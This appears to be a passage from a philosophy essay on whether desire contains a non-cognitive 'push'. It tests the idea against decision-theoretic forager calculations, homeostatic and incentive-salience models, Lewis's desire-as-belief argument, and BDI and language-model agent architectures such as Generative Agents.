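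Quinn doesn't say whether Radio Man ever pauses before acting on his urge. Suppose he does, and stands in front of a silent radio wondering whether to turn it on. He feels like doing it but can find nothing to be said in its favour. A woman who skips down an empty corridor might also say she did it just because she felt like it, but she probably expected it to be fun. Schapiro's account explains why a push doesn't make an action reasonable by itself, since being inclined to act is different from deciding that one may as well, but it doesn't give Radio Man a reason to turn the radio on.

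### Whether the missing element can be mistaken

Radio Man's disposition can't be incorrect. If he thought that it is good for radios to be on, as in Quinn's account, that thought would be true or false, and so would a belief about reasons, as in Gregory's. An appearance of value can be misleading. On Shaw's account, the impulse to treat something as a reason can also go wrong, just as a skilled archer can miss. Each of these theories holds that an action makes sense because of something that can be correct or incorrect.

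Friedrich rejects this. Someone who imagines an elephant in the room makes no mistake if there isn't one, but she does if she believes there is one or seems to see one. He thinks that desire resembles imagining in this respect. If a woman believes that it would be valuable to have flowers on her grave, we can press her for evidence, but if she simply wants them there, she can reply that this is just what she wants, and she has got nothing wrong. A felt need could therefore make an action reasonable while remaining non-cognitive.

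A felt need still isn't a push in the sense that matters to Airaksinen. Friedrich suggests that a desire moves someone because they see its object in a favourable light, whereas a push moves them regardless of how they see it. Radio Man's disposition and a felt need would both be non-cognitive, but only the felt need could make sense of what he does.

Pleasure is harder to classify. Smithies says that to feel pleasure in something is to represent it as good, which suggests that pleasure in something worthless is a kind of error. Carruthers says much the same. Friedrich replies that a person who enjoys a wall's being red does not fall short of any standard, even if there is nothing valuable about red walls. Friedrich's view seems stronger, because when we do call someone's enjoyment a mistake, as when a man relishes the thought of a drink that is in fact poisoned, we can usually trace the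 mistake to a belief.

Defenders of a purely motivational view keep desire non-cognitive by adding nothing to the push that could be mistaken, but they still face the problem of Radio Man. Their rivals' views don't remove his push either. Suppose he came to love the glow of the dial. Turning on radios would then make sense for him, but the old disposition might still move his hand, and he might have reached for the switch just as quickly without the pleasure. Quinn stipulated what moves Radio Man, so the case can't show how often ordinary desires work like this.

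## A forager in numbers: where a push enters a model of choice

A forager can eat a fine dish, which is worth 5 to her, eat stale bread, which is worth 1, or do something else, such as mend her basket, which is worth 3. Decision theorists call these numbers utilities. In standard expected-utility theory, she takes the option with the highest utility. If an option has several possible outcomes, its utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability. She eats the dish if she can get it, and mends her basket if there is only bread.

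Now suppose that everything becomes more urgent for her. We might try to represent this by adding 10 to every utility, which gives 15, 11 and 13, or by multiplying every utility by 10, which gives 50, 10 and 30. Neither change affects what she does. She still ranks the dish first and the bread last, and her attitude to gambles stays the same. At the start, an even chance of the dish or the bread is worth 3 to her, the same as mending the basket. Both are worth 13 after the addition and 30 after the multiplication. The new numbers represent the same preferences, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius readings can represent the same temperature.

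Standard theory therefore cannot represent a push that raises the urgency of everything equally. A push can affect her choices only if it acts on some options more than others, as hunger does.

### Hunger that acts only on food

Suppose hunger adds 6 to the value of each food and doesn't change the value of mending the basket. The dish is now worth 11, the bread 7 and the basket 3. If hunger instead multiplies the value of each food by 4, the dish is worth 20, the bread 4 and the basket still 3. Either way, the bread is now worth more than mending the basket, so if there is no dish, she eats bread she would have passed over an hour ago. But the gap between the two foods stays at 4 if hunger adds, and grows to 16 if it multiplies.

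The gap matters because people don't always take the best option. Modellers often allow for this with a rule called softmax, which makes better options more likely without making them certain:

probability of an option = e^(its utility) ÷ sum of e^(utility) over all the options

Here *e* is about 2.718. The table gives the forager's chance of taking each option, and her chance of eating the bread if someone else has taken the dish, leaving only the bread and the basket.

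| | Dish | Bread | Basket | Bread, if there is no dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hungry (5, 1, 3) | 86.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Hunger adds 6 (11, 7, 3) | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 98.2% |
| Hunger multiplies by 4 (20, 4, 3) | over 99.99% | about 0.00001% | under 0.00001% | 73.1% |

Softmax can also represent one kind of overall urgency that standard theory can't. If we multiply all three original utilities by 4, every difference between the options grows and the forager becomes more decisive, so her chance of choosing the dish rises from 86.7 to 99.97 per cent. Adding the same amount to all three utilities still changes nothing, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor.

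The version in which hunger adds 6 fits Airaksinen's view that the pull selects the object while the push explains the urgency. Hunger raises the forager's chance of eating something from 88 per cent to almost 100, but when she eats, she chooses the dish over the bread 98.2 per cent of the time whether or not she is hungry. When hunger instead multiplies the foods' attraction, the push also affects which food she chooses, because it enlarges the difference in attraction between them.

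When both foods are in front of her, the hungry forager is as choosy as before if hunger adds, and much choosier if it multiplies. She is less choosy only about what she will accept when there is nothing better, as the last column shows. This may be enough to support Airaksinen's remark that a starving person eats anything. People do see a starving man eat stale bread he would normally refuse, but they rarely see him choose it over a good meal.

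The starving man also takes whatever is nearest, and a delay can explain this. Suppose the bread is in the forager's bag, the dish is an hour's walk away, and an hour's wait halves what a food is worth to her now. When she isn't hungry, the dish is worth half of 5, or 2.5, and the bread is worth 1, so she walks. If hunger adds 6 to each food, the dish is worth half of 11, or 5.5, and the bread is worth 7, so she eats the bread. If hunger instead multiplies each food's value by 4, the dish is worth 10 and the bread 4, so she still walks. A push that adds the same amount to every food can therefore make a person switch to the closest one, while a push that multiplies every food's value by the same number leaves the choice unchanged.

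We could instead suppose that hunger makes her choices more erratic. If hunger adds 6 and we also divide every utility by 4 before applying softmax, she takes the dish 66.5 per cent of the time, takes the bread 24.5 per cent and mends her basket 9 per cent. She is less selective between the foods, but she also mends her basket far more often while starving than she did when hunger only added 6, which was 0.03 per cent of the time. This describes someone confused by hunger better than someone driven by it to eat.

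### Several kinds of strength

The model gives the forager one number for each option, and this number stands for every sense in which a desire can be strong. Burdman (2025), in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, argues that there is no single thing to measure. A desire may be strong because the person feels it intensely, values its object highly, or is strongly inclined to act on it. It may also be strong because it lasts despite everything that might undermine it, or because it keeps coming back. Burdman thinks none of these is the real strength of the desire, though one may matter more than another for a particular purpose.

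Burdman supports this with cases in which a desire's strength doesn't match how intensely it is felt. A psychiatrist feels sexually attracted to a patient, and at that moment she feels the attraction more intensely than her wish to do the right thing. Yet that wish may well be stronger, and she may act on it. Burdman wants to see his daughter again more than almost anything, but the desire stays in the background while he writes because he is confident that he will see her. If he came to think that he might never see her again, he would be desperate. He thinks that his belief and how the desire feels would change, but not how much he wants to see her. Similarly, smokers report stronger cravings when experimenters lead them to expect a cigarette soon.

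The daughter case is a problem for anyone who infers a push from a feeling of urgency. Airaksinen measures urgency partly by what a person will give up or endure, and by that measure Burdman's desire may be just as urgent when he is calmly writing his paper as when he feels desperate. His desperation would show that he had received bad news, and only indirectly how strong the desire had been all along.

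Recurrence is even harder to represent with a single number. Burdman notes that people with an addiction can typically resist each urge to take the drug, but abstaining is hard because the urges return so often. If a man has a 95 per cent chance of resisting each urge, independently of the others, he has about a 60 per cent chance of resisting ten in a row, but only a 0.6 per cent chance of resisting a hundred. To represent this in the forager, we would change how often she considers eating and keep the utility of food fixed. Someone who saw only that she always ended up eating might wrongly conclude that food had become worth more to her.

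Burdman also describes a person who badly wants a war to end but believes that nothing she could do would help. She keeps thinking about the war and can't ignore the news, but the desire doesn't incline her to do anything. Her desire is strong in some of his senses but has no motivational strength. Airaksinen's push may contribute to only some of these dimensions of strength. If so, we need a more exact question than whether a desire contains a push, such as whether something other than the value of the object affects how readily a person acts, or how often the desire returns.

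### Reward as a return to balance

The number 6 for hunger was arbitrary. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a way to calculate such numbers from the state of the body. They start from Hull's idea that animals find it rewarding to reduce a need, and combine it with reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take. For each quantity that the body regulates, such as water or temperature, there is a set point, the ideal level. The *drive* measures how far the body is from its set points:

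drive = (sum of |set point − current level|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

The sum runs over all the regulated quantities, and *n* and *m* are numbers that determine how steeply the drive grows. The *reward* of an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

If we consider only water and let *n* be twice *m*, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. Suppose the set point is 100 and a drink adds 4. An animal at level 90 is 10 short, so its drive is 100. The drink takes it to 94, where its drive is 36, so the reward is 64. At level 98, the animal starts 2 short and ends 2 over. Its drive is 4 both before and after, so the reward is 0. At level 99, the drink is a punishment because its reward is −8.

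The amount matters in the same way. At level 90, a drink that adds 10 has a reward of 100, one that adds 12 has a reward of 96, and one that adds 20 has a reward of 0. In many earlier models, the reward was the size of the outcome multiplied by the degree of deprivation, so a bigger drink was always better. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that experimenters could test their model against these earlier models by giving slightly deprived animals more than they need.

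Other needs also affect the reward. Let *n* be 4 and *m* be 2, and suppose that the thirsty animal at level 90 is also 10 units short of food. Its drive is now the square root of 10⁴ + 10⁴, about 141, and the drink reduces it to the square root of 6⁴ + 10⁴, about 106. The reward for the drink is therefore about 35, compared with 64 when the animal wasn't hungry, though it is just as short of water in both cases. Keramati and Gutkin count this as a success, because animals seem to have competing needs. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

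The model has to discount future rewards, which means giving them less weight the later they come. Otherwise, the rewards along any path add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, whatever happens in between. An animal that goes from 90 to 94 to 98 collects 64 and then 32, a total of 96. An animal that first sinks from 90 to 50 and then recovers to 98 collects −2,400 and then 2,496, which is also 96, though it may nearly have died. If the second reward counts for nine-tenths as much, the total is 92.8 for the first animal and −153.6 for the second. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, with discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps the body closest to its set points.

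Drive in this model is a poor match for Russell's discomfort, although both are a distance from rest. An animal at level 90 with no water in reach has a drive of 100 whatever it does, so the drive makes no difference to its choice. A need affects behaviour only through how much each available outcome would reduce it, so the model contains no bare restlessness. An animal can also act before it has any need. In one experiment, a cue regularly came before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, and rats gradually learned to counteract the fall. When the experimenters left out the alcohol, the cue alone made the rats' temperature rise above normal. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent whose temperature was still at the set point learned to respond this way because the response would keep it closer to the set point later. Since the agent had no discomfort yet, it is hard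 to say that discomfort pushed it to act.

The model also includes an estimate of what food or drink will do for the animal. An animal can't wait until it has digested its food to learn how rewarding it was, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that taste and smell provide this estimate. They suggest that animals work for saccharin because its sweetness makes them overestimate how much it will reduce their need. Similarly, thirsty animals in one experiment learned to use a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach, where they couldn't taste it. The reward of a drink thus depends on how dry the animal is, a fact about its body, and on an estimate of what the drink will do, which can be correct or incorrect. If this is how hunger and thirst work, even the drive-based desires are partly cognitive.

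Keramati and Gutkin explain overeating by adding another term, *T*, for the appeal that very tasty food has regardless of need. We can derive the forager's numbers by borrowing this term and setting *T* to 5 for the dish and 1 for the bread. Suppose that each food contains one unit of energy and that her drive is again the squared distance from the set point. When she is half a unit short, eating takes her half a unit over, so her drive doesn't fall and the foods are worth 5 and 1. When she is 3.5 units short, eating lowers her drive from 12.25 to 6.25, a fall of 6, so the foods are worth 11 and 7. Hunger therefore adds the same amount to both foods if they are equally nourishing. If the dish were also more nourishing, hunger would widen the gap between them, so whether hunger makes a person choosier may depend on which foods are available.

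### Wanting something more than one expects to like it

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) offer a different model in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. It concerns signals, such as the lever that had come before a mouthful of brine. An animal learns and stores the value of what follows the signal. When the signal appears again, the state of the animal's body changes the stored value by a factor, κ (kappa). When κ is 1, the signal has its learned value. A κ above 1 represents an appetite or the effect of certain drugs, and a κ below 1 represents being full.

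Like hunger in the forager, κ can act in two ways. It can multiply the learned value, or its logarithm can be added to that value. Multiplying can make an attractive signal more or less attractive, but it can't make a repellent signal attractive. Suppose the animal has learned to value a signal for brine at −1.3, a figure from one of the simulations. If κ is 5, multiplying gives −6.5, so the signal would repel a salt-starved animal even more strongly. Adding the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6, gives +0.3, so the signal would attract it. The model therefore needs addition to explain the rats that gnawed the salt lever.

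Suppose that three brines are worth −1, −2 and −3 to an animal. Adding 4 gives 3, 2 and 1, so the least bad brine becomes the most attractive. A negative κ could also produce a reversal, but it would turn the animal's preferences upside down. Multiplying by −1, for example, would make the nastiest brine the best. Zhang and colleagues think addition is closer to what usually happens.

Each appetite has its own κ. A shortage of salt raises the value of signals for salt but not of signals for sugar, just as hunger affects the forager's foods but not her basket. Changing one κ can therefore change what an animal does, which a uniform change to all its rewards could not.

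In their model, κ acts only on the reward that is about to arrive. They tested this with two signals in a row, followed by sugar. Suppose the sugar is worth 1, each step of delay reduces its value to nine-tenths, and a drug sets κ at 4. The second signal is then worth 4, because the sugar comes directly after it, while the first is still worth 0.9, as it was before the drug. The researchers gave some rats amphetamine, repeated earlier doses of it, or both, and then recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region through which signals about reward pass. They report that the drug treatments strengthened the response to the second signal in particular. The rats also poked their noses into the sugar dish much more during the second signal than during the first. In a model where the drug simply taught the rats that sugar was better, there would be no change until they tasted the sugar again.

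κ does not change the animal's expectations, which is the most important feature of this approach for the belief-desire model. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the value that governs a choice from the value the agent predicts, and they describe a "firewall" between them. The forager could therefore expect the bread to be worth 1 but pick it up as if it were worth 7, much as the former smoker reached for a cigarette he did not expect to enjoy. The difference of 6 would be a push in the full sense, since it moves her regardless of how good the bread seems to her.

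In Keramati and Gutkin's model, by contrast, the bread really is worth 7 to a hungry forager, because it does more for her, and she would be right to expect this. Yet both foragers have the utilities 11, 7 and 3, and they make the same choices. We can't tell from their choices alone whether hunger pushes them or makes the food better. We also need to know what they expect from the food and what they get from it. Experimenters try to find this out in rats by watching their faces for signs of pleasure. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) illustrates the difficulty by applying the homeostatic approach to salt appetite, the rival model's main example.

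Keramati and Gutkin object that κ can't explain preparation for a need that hasn't arisen. In the alcohol experiment, the rat's temperature was normal when the cue appeared, so nothing in its body should have raised κ. This is a fair objection if the incentive model has to explain all motivation, but Zhang and colleagues meant the model to cover only the pull of signals, and they suppose that habits and deliberate expectations work alongside it. The homeostatic model has the opposite weakness because, in its simplest form, an agent has to experience a state before it can learn what is rewarding in that state, whereas the salt rats needed no such experience.

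### Choosing what to do and how hard to do it

Niv, Joel and Dayan, in *A normative perspective on motivation* (2006), treat a motivational state as a mapping from outcomes to utilities. On this view, the forager has one list of utilities when she is full and another when she is hungry, so we don't need to add a push to them. If she deliberates, hunger can direct her straight to the outcomes that are now more valuable. If she acts out of habit, the new list doesn't help her, because a habit doesn't depend on the current value of its outcome. Niv and colleagues suggest that a habit can direct her properly only in the states in which she acquired it, so if she has always walked past the bakery when full, she may also walk past it when hungry.

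Hunger nevertheless seems to affect habits, which makes it useful to distinguish directing behaviour towards a goal from energizing it. Niv, Daw and Dayan (2005), in *How fast to work*, note that hungrier animals work harder for food, and sometimes also for irrelevant rewards such as water. This looks like Hull's drive and the overall urgency that standard theory leaves out.

Their explanation is that an agent chooses how fast to act as well as what to do. Acting fast takes more effort, but acting slowly uses up time in which she could be earning other rewards. We can see the effect in a simplified calculation. Suppose that taking *t* minutes over a task costs 4 ÷ *t* in effort, and that each minute costs *R*, the average reward she could otherwise earn in a minute. The total cost is

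4 ÷ *t* + *R* × *t*

and it is lowest when *t* is the square root of 4 ÷ *R*. If *R* is 1, she should take 2 minutes. If hunger makes food more valuable and raises *R* to 4, she should take 1 minute. The higher cost of time applies to everything she does, so she should fetch water twice as fast too, though water is no more valuable than before. Niv (2007) connects this average reward with the background level of dopamine, and divides the effects of motivation into those that are specific to an outcome and those that apply to all of them.

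This resolves an apparent conflict with the homeostatic model, in which hunger makes water less rewarding. A hungry animal may be less likely to choose water but still work faster for it when it does. Adding a constant can matter for the same reason. If every reward in the forager's world rises by 10, her choices among the dish, the bread and the basket stay the same, but she loses more reward with each minute she wastes, so she should hurry.

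It is less clear that the hurry is a push. On this account, an agent who knows what her time is worth has a good reason to hurry, and a non-cognitive force would add nothing. But this explains her hurry only when saving time could bring her more of what she wants. Suppose the forager is hungry and knows that no food will arrive before evening, however quickly she works. If she still fetches water at twice her usual speed, the value of her time doesn't explain it, and her energy looks much more like a push. The people who squeezed too hard for larger rewards, and lost money by it, also used more force than a sensible concern with time or effort would justify.

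### Whether a belief could set the strength of a desire

On a cognitive account, the forager's beliefs explain how urgently she wants the bread. The most ambitious version would identify the strength of her desire with a belief. In a paper called *Desire as Belief* (1988), long before Gregory's book of the same title, David Lewis used decision theory to argue that this is impossible. He was defending the Humean view that people are moved entirely by desire. His target was the thesis that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes that it would be good:

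V(A) = C(A is good)

A is any statement, such as "I find mushrooms today". V(A) is how much the forager desires that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. C is her credence, the probability she gives to a statement. Her credence in a statement *given A* is her credence in it once she has learned that A is true.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, sets out a simple version of the argument. Lewis assumed that learning A doesn't change how desirable A is. This is plausible because we judge how desirable it would be to find mushrooms by thinking about the cases in which she finds them, and learning that she has found them rules out only the others. But if the thesis is true, then after she learns A, her desire for A must equal her credence that A is good given A. So the two credences must be equal:

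C(A is good, given A) = C(A is good)

In other words, her opinion about whether finding mushrooms would be good must be independent of whether she finds any. Because the thesis is supposed to be true of every rational person at all times, the equation must still hold whatever she learns.

Suppose the forager begins with four equally likely cases. A reliable friend then tells her that at least one of two things is true: she will find mushrooms, or finding them would be good.

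| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| She finds some, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She finds some, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She finds none, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She finds none, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before her friend speaks, her credence that finding mushrooms would be good is 1/2. It is also 1/2 given that she finds some, so the equation holds. The news rules out the last case and makes the other three equally likely. Her credence that finding mushrooms would be good rises to 2/3, but it is still 1/2 given that she finds some. According to the thesis, she now desires to find mushrooms to degree 2/3, but would desire it only to degree 1/2 if she learned that she had found them. This contradicts the assumption that learning A does not change how desirable A is. Since she updated her beliefs in the standard way, Lewis concluded that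 the thesis was false.

In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) argue that the assumption conflicts with the decision theory Lewis himself used. There is also an intuitive reason to doubt it. If the desirability of finding mushrooms is how welcome the news would be, it can't stay the same after she has found them, because finding them is no longer news.

Huw Price accepted the argument but changed the thesis. In *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989), he proposed that the strength of a desire for A equals the person's credence that A is good *given A*. In the example, this is 1/2 both before and after the friend speaks, so the problem disappears. The change also makes sense in its own right, because how much the forager wants to find mushrooms shouldn't depend on whether they would have been good in the cases where she finds none.

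Lewis replied in 1996 that Price's thesis was a different and bolder one, on which there is a single objective good and any two rational people with the same beliefs must have the same desires. He didn't try to refute it. Campbell answers that "good" may pick out something different for each person, so two foragers could agree on all the facts while one cares about taste and the other about health. He also argues that the original thesis, properly understood, implies that a person's credence that A is good is already a credence given A, so the four equally likely cases misrepresent her state of mind from the start. He admits that this faces a difficulty, because Lewis had argued earlier that no statement could have a probability that always matched a conditional probability in this way. Campbell regards that result as controversial, but it makes Price's version safer.

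In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) suggest two replies that Lewis's opponent could make to the argument. She could adopt causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about rather than what it would indicate, or she could say that the argument applies only to extremely idealised agents. Lewis had an answer to the first reply. He was a causal decision theorist about which acts to choose, but he thought the older, evidential theory was right about which states of affairs are desirable. Winning a million dollars, for example, is desirable even for someone who can do nothing to win it. The second reply seems more helpful to Airaksinen's cognitive account, since he wants to explain the desires of ordinary people, whose credences rarely satisfy exact equations.

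In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit (2004) later found another way to avoid Lewis's conclusion. They observe that Lewis keeps the meaning of "A is good" fixed while the person's credences change. If what counts as good depends partly on her state of mind, the statement whose probability matches her desire may change as she learns, and the proof fails. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, because we can always find some statement with the right probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that the reply works even if it is easy, and that several serious theories of ethics make goodness relative to the agent in this way. If they are right, hunger might strengthen a desire by changing what "good" means for the hungry person, without a separate push.

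The most useful reply for a model of choice comes from Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*. He holds that a rational person desires things in proportion to how good she expects them to be, not how confident she is that they are good. Suppose the forager is certain that the bread has a goodness of 1, which is slightly good, and thinks an unfamiliar fruit has an even chance of being worth 10 or nothing. Under Lewis's thesis, she would want the bread more, because she is more confident that it is good. On Broome's view, she would want the fruit more, because its expected goodness is 5 and the bread's is 1. Broome shows that his view is consistent with decision theory, and he thinks Humeans and their opponents should both accept it.

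Lewis's theorem therefore gives little support to the view that desire contains a push. At most, it counts against one exact equation between desire and belief. A cognitive account needs only the weaker claim that beliefs explain how strong a desire is, and Broome's version of that claim is consistent with the theorem. His version also fits the hungry forager, who may correctly believe that bread will do her more good now than after lunch. That belief could explain all of the extra 6.

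We could test this by giving her a drug that makes her feel hungry when her body needs no food, and telling her what it does. If the 6 came from her belief that she needed food, the bread's value should fall back to 1, and she should mend her basket. If she still chooses the bread, she may expect it to taste better while she feels hungry, so we should also ask her how much she expects to enjoy it. If she expects to enjoy it no more than she would after lunch and sees no other benefit in eating it, her beliefs no longer explain the extra 6.

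## Software agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions

Since the 1990s, programmers have built software agents around a list of beliefs and a list of desires. Many of these agents follow the belief-desire-intention architecture, or BDI, which is based on ideas from the philosopher Michael Bratman. For Bratman, an intention, unlike a desire, involves commitment. A woman may want both to go to a party and to stay at home, but once she intends to go, she starts planning how to get there. A programmer has to supply everything a BDI agent needs in order to act, so we can check whether any of it is a non-cognitive push.

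### From a stored goal to an action

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the standard BDI cycle. For example, a BDI program might control a robot that carries things around an office building.

1. **Update beliefs.** The robot's sensors show that the lift doors aren't opening. A belief revision function compares this with the stored belief that the lift works, and replaces that belief.
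2. **Generate options.** From its beliefs and current intentions, the program produces a list of desires, such as taking a parcel to room 12, fetching paper from the basement and recharging the battery. The desires on this list may conflict with each other.
3. **Select intentions.** A filter removes the desires that seem impossible given the program's beliefs. The robot can't use stairs, so the paper has to wait. Intentions must also be consistent, and the robot can't deliver a parcel while it recharges, so the filter keeps only the delivery.
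4. **Execute a plan.** The program looks up a plan for delivering parcels, which a programmer has usually written in advance, and starts the motors. Then the cycle begins again.

A desire in this program is a stored description of a state of affairs, such as the parcel being in room 12. Without the selection step, the robot would have a list of desires but stand still, as in Airaksinen's example of the car magazines. Selection makes the robot use its battery to pursue one of them. Since Airaksinen calls a desire actual when the agent is ready to invest in it, selection seems to play the role he gives to the push.

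### Whether selection is a push

Selection does this job differently, however. A push moves an agent independently of reasons, whereas the filter checks whether a goal is possible and whether it conflicts with what the robot is already doing. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) calls such checks adoption filters and gives human approval as another example. If the building manager has to approve each delivery, her approval makes the goal operative but doesn't strengthen the robot's desire to deliver the parcel. The filter's checks are closer to the conditions in Airaksinen's definition of rational desire, such as thinking that one can get what one desires.

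The robot's preference for delivering the parcel over recharging is harder to classify. Suppose the programmer gave delivery a priority of 7 and recharging a priority of 4. We could read the 7 as how good the delivery is, which would make it a pull, or as how strongly the goal moves the robot, which would make it a push. Nothing in the program determines which reading is correct. The hungry forager could have a push because the value that governed her choice could differ from the value she expected to get. A program that stores only one number for each goal can't represent that difference, so selection is better described as a functional stand-in for a push.

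A BDI agent's commitment to its intentions looks more like a push. The agent doesn't reconsider its plans every time something changes, because constant replanning would waste effort and make it unpredictable. Suppose an urgent letter arrives while the robot is halfway to room 12, and the robot would rank the letter above the parcel if it were choosing afresh. The robot carries on with the parcel until the program next reconsiders, so for a while its behaviour doesn't follow its own ranking. But commitment only keeps an existing intention in place, so it can't explain how a desire became an intention.

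A defender of the push could say that the programmer supplied it by instructing the robot to carry out whatever is on its list of intentions, since nothing would happen without that instruction. This is true, but the instruction is the same for every goal, so it can't explain why the robot pursues one goal and not another. Similarly, the general connection between valuing and effort that patients with auto-activation deficit seem to lack can't explain why a person pursues one goal and not another.

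### Adding needs and urges

Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, complain that BDI gives no account of where desires come from or how they change in strength. Some earlier designs had already tried to fill this gap. *PCT and Beyond* (2016), for example, puts needs before desires and desires before intentions. Mikeda and Goertzel develop the idea for agents that hold conversations. The needs of such an agent include being competent, reducing uncertainty and staying on good terms with the user. Each need has a target level, and a shortfall produces an urge:

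urge = importance × φ(target − current level)

Here φ (phi) is a curve, for instance an S-shaped one, that makes large shortfalls disproportionately urgent. If φ is 0.05 for a shortfall of 0.2 and 0.95 for a shortfall of 0.8, then a shortfall four times as large produces an urge 19 times as strong.

The program evaluates possible actions in two ways. A fast evaluation responds mainly to the most pressing need, and a slow one weighs up all the agent's goals. The program then mixes them:

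preference = λ × fast preference + (1 − λ) × slow preference

The weight λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. It rises with urgency and with the total strength of the urges, and falls when the situation requires careful thought. In one of Mikeda and Goertzel's examples, a distressed student arrives for a session with a program that teaches meditation. The fast evaluation favours expressing empathy alone, while the slow one favours expressing empathy and then guiding the student's breathing. Suppose the fast evaluation scores these options 0.8 and 0.2, and the slow one 0.3 and 0.7. If λ is 0.3, empathy alone gets 0.45 and empathy with breathing gets 0.55, so the program chooses the breathing exercise. If greater urgency raises λ to 0.8, the scores become 0.70 and 0.30, and the program chooses empathy alone.

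In this example, urgency reverses the choice although the slow evaluation hasn't changed. This is much closer to a push than anything in the basic BDI cycle. The match is imperfect because the fast evaluation also ranks the options, though only by the most pressing need. The program also has to estimate its needs from the conversation and may get them wrong, so the push would have a partly cognitive source. Mikeda and Goertzel present the design as a partly formalised proposal, not a complete working system, so we don't yet know how such an agent would behave.

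Other researchers add motivation to agents that run on a language model, a program trained on text to produce more text. *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025) prompts the model to estimate a character's initial hunger and fatigue, on a scale from 0 to 1, from details such as her age and health, the time and the weather. A person's hunger comes from going without food, but the agent's starts as a guess about how hungry such a person would be. *POSIM* (2026), which simulates arguments on social media, comes closer to a cognitive account of the push. Its agents' motives come from their beliefs (in a broad sense that includes their emotional state), and each motive has one of five levels of intensity. For example, an angry agent with a strongly negative view of an event gets a stronger motive to vent.

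In *Emotional Cognitive Modeling Framework with Desire-Driven Objective Optimization for LLM-empowered Agent* (2025), agents pursue income, health and social rank, and only a change of emotion can make them reorder these desires. If an agent that is chasing income goes from sadness to surprise, the program checks all three, finds that the agent's health is poor, and puts health first. If its health had declined without a change of emotion, the agent would have kept chasing income. An emotion, rather than a judgement about what matters, therefore controls when the agent's desires change, as a naturalistic account would lead us to expect. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) instead proposes agents that weigh competing values, on the grounds that needs such as hunger are often merely reactive.

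In some of these designs, the language model's instructions state how strong a desire is. If they describe a motive as very strong, the model can work out what a strongly motivated person would do. The label then affects behaviour only as information about the character, so it describes a push without giving the agent one. Mikeda and Goertzel's λ, by contrast, changes the choice directly, and nothing in the program has to interpret it.

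Researchers have paid much less attention to desires than to the rest of the BDI cycle. Of the 98 papers that Agiollo and Omicini survey, 62 use machine learning for planning and 46 use it to represent beliefs. Only three use it to filter intentions, and none use it to generate options. The survey's table of desire representations lists 15 works, although its text gives the number as six. Nine of the 15 represent desires as vectors, which are lists of numbers inside a neural network, and most of the others represent them as text. Several of the vectors encode a guess about what another agent wants. Agiollo and Omicini note that most of the papers on language-model designs hardly discuss how they model desires. An advantage of text is that we can read it and follow a goal from the sentence that states it to the behaviour it produces.

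### Isabella's party

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) used the language model then behind ChatGPT to generate the behaviour of 25 characters in a simulated town. They wrote a paragraph about each character's occupation and relationships, and the program stored each phrase as one of the character's first memories. They gave one character, Isabella Rodriguez, the intent to plan a Valentine's Day party from 5 to 7 p.m. at Hobbs Cafe, where she works. In BDI terms, she started with an intention, so the program never had to select the party from a list of desires.

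The program records what Isabella sees and does as a growing list of sentences. This list soon becomes too long for the model, so the program gives each memory a score with three parts:

- *Recency* starts at 1 and falls by half a per cent for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory.
- *Importance* is the model's own rating of the memory from 1 to 10.
- *Relevance* measures how similar the memory is to the current situation.

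The program puts all three on the same scale, adds them up, and passes the highest-scoring memories to the model. Two or three times a day, the model also draws general conclusions from recent memories, which the program stores alongside them. The model uses this material to outline Isabella's day, then breaks the outline into smaller and smaller actions. The plan is also added to her memory. At each step, the model writes a sentence about what Isabella is doing, and the program turns it into movements on a map.

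Isabella invited friends and customers as she met them, and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating the cafe with her friend Maria's help. That night Maria invited Klaus; her description includes a crush on him. Five characters came to the cafe at five o'clock the next day.

The best candidate for a push is the recency score, because it affects what Isabella does but does not depend on how good the party seems. Suppose the program last retrieved the party an hour ago and a wish to visit her family two days ago. Their recency scores are 0.995 and about 0.79. If they are equally important and relevant and there is room for only one, the party will go into the model's prompt. Each retrieval also resets the recency score, so a goal that is retrieved often tends to keep being retrieved, a little like the recurring urges in Burdman's account of addiction. But recency works the same way for all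 memories, including the memory that the refrigerator is empty, and it adds no force to a goal once the goal is in the prompt.

### The argument that Isabella wants a party

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that agents like Isabella satisfy most leading theories of desire. They take the desire to be a sentence in the agent's memory that describes what it desires. Isabella's invitations and decorations fit the action-based theory, which they call dispositional. Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett, attribute desires to a system if doing so explains its behaviour better than treating it as a mere mechanism would. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini observe that, without the goal of a party, it would be hard to see what Isabella's many conversations had in common.

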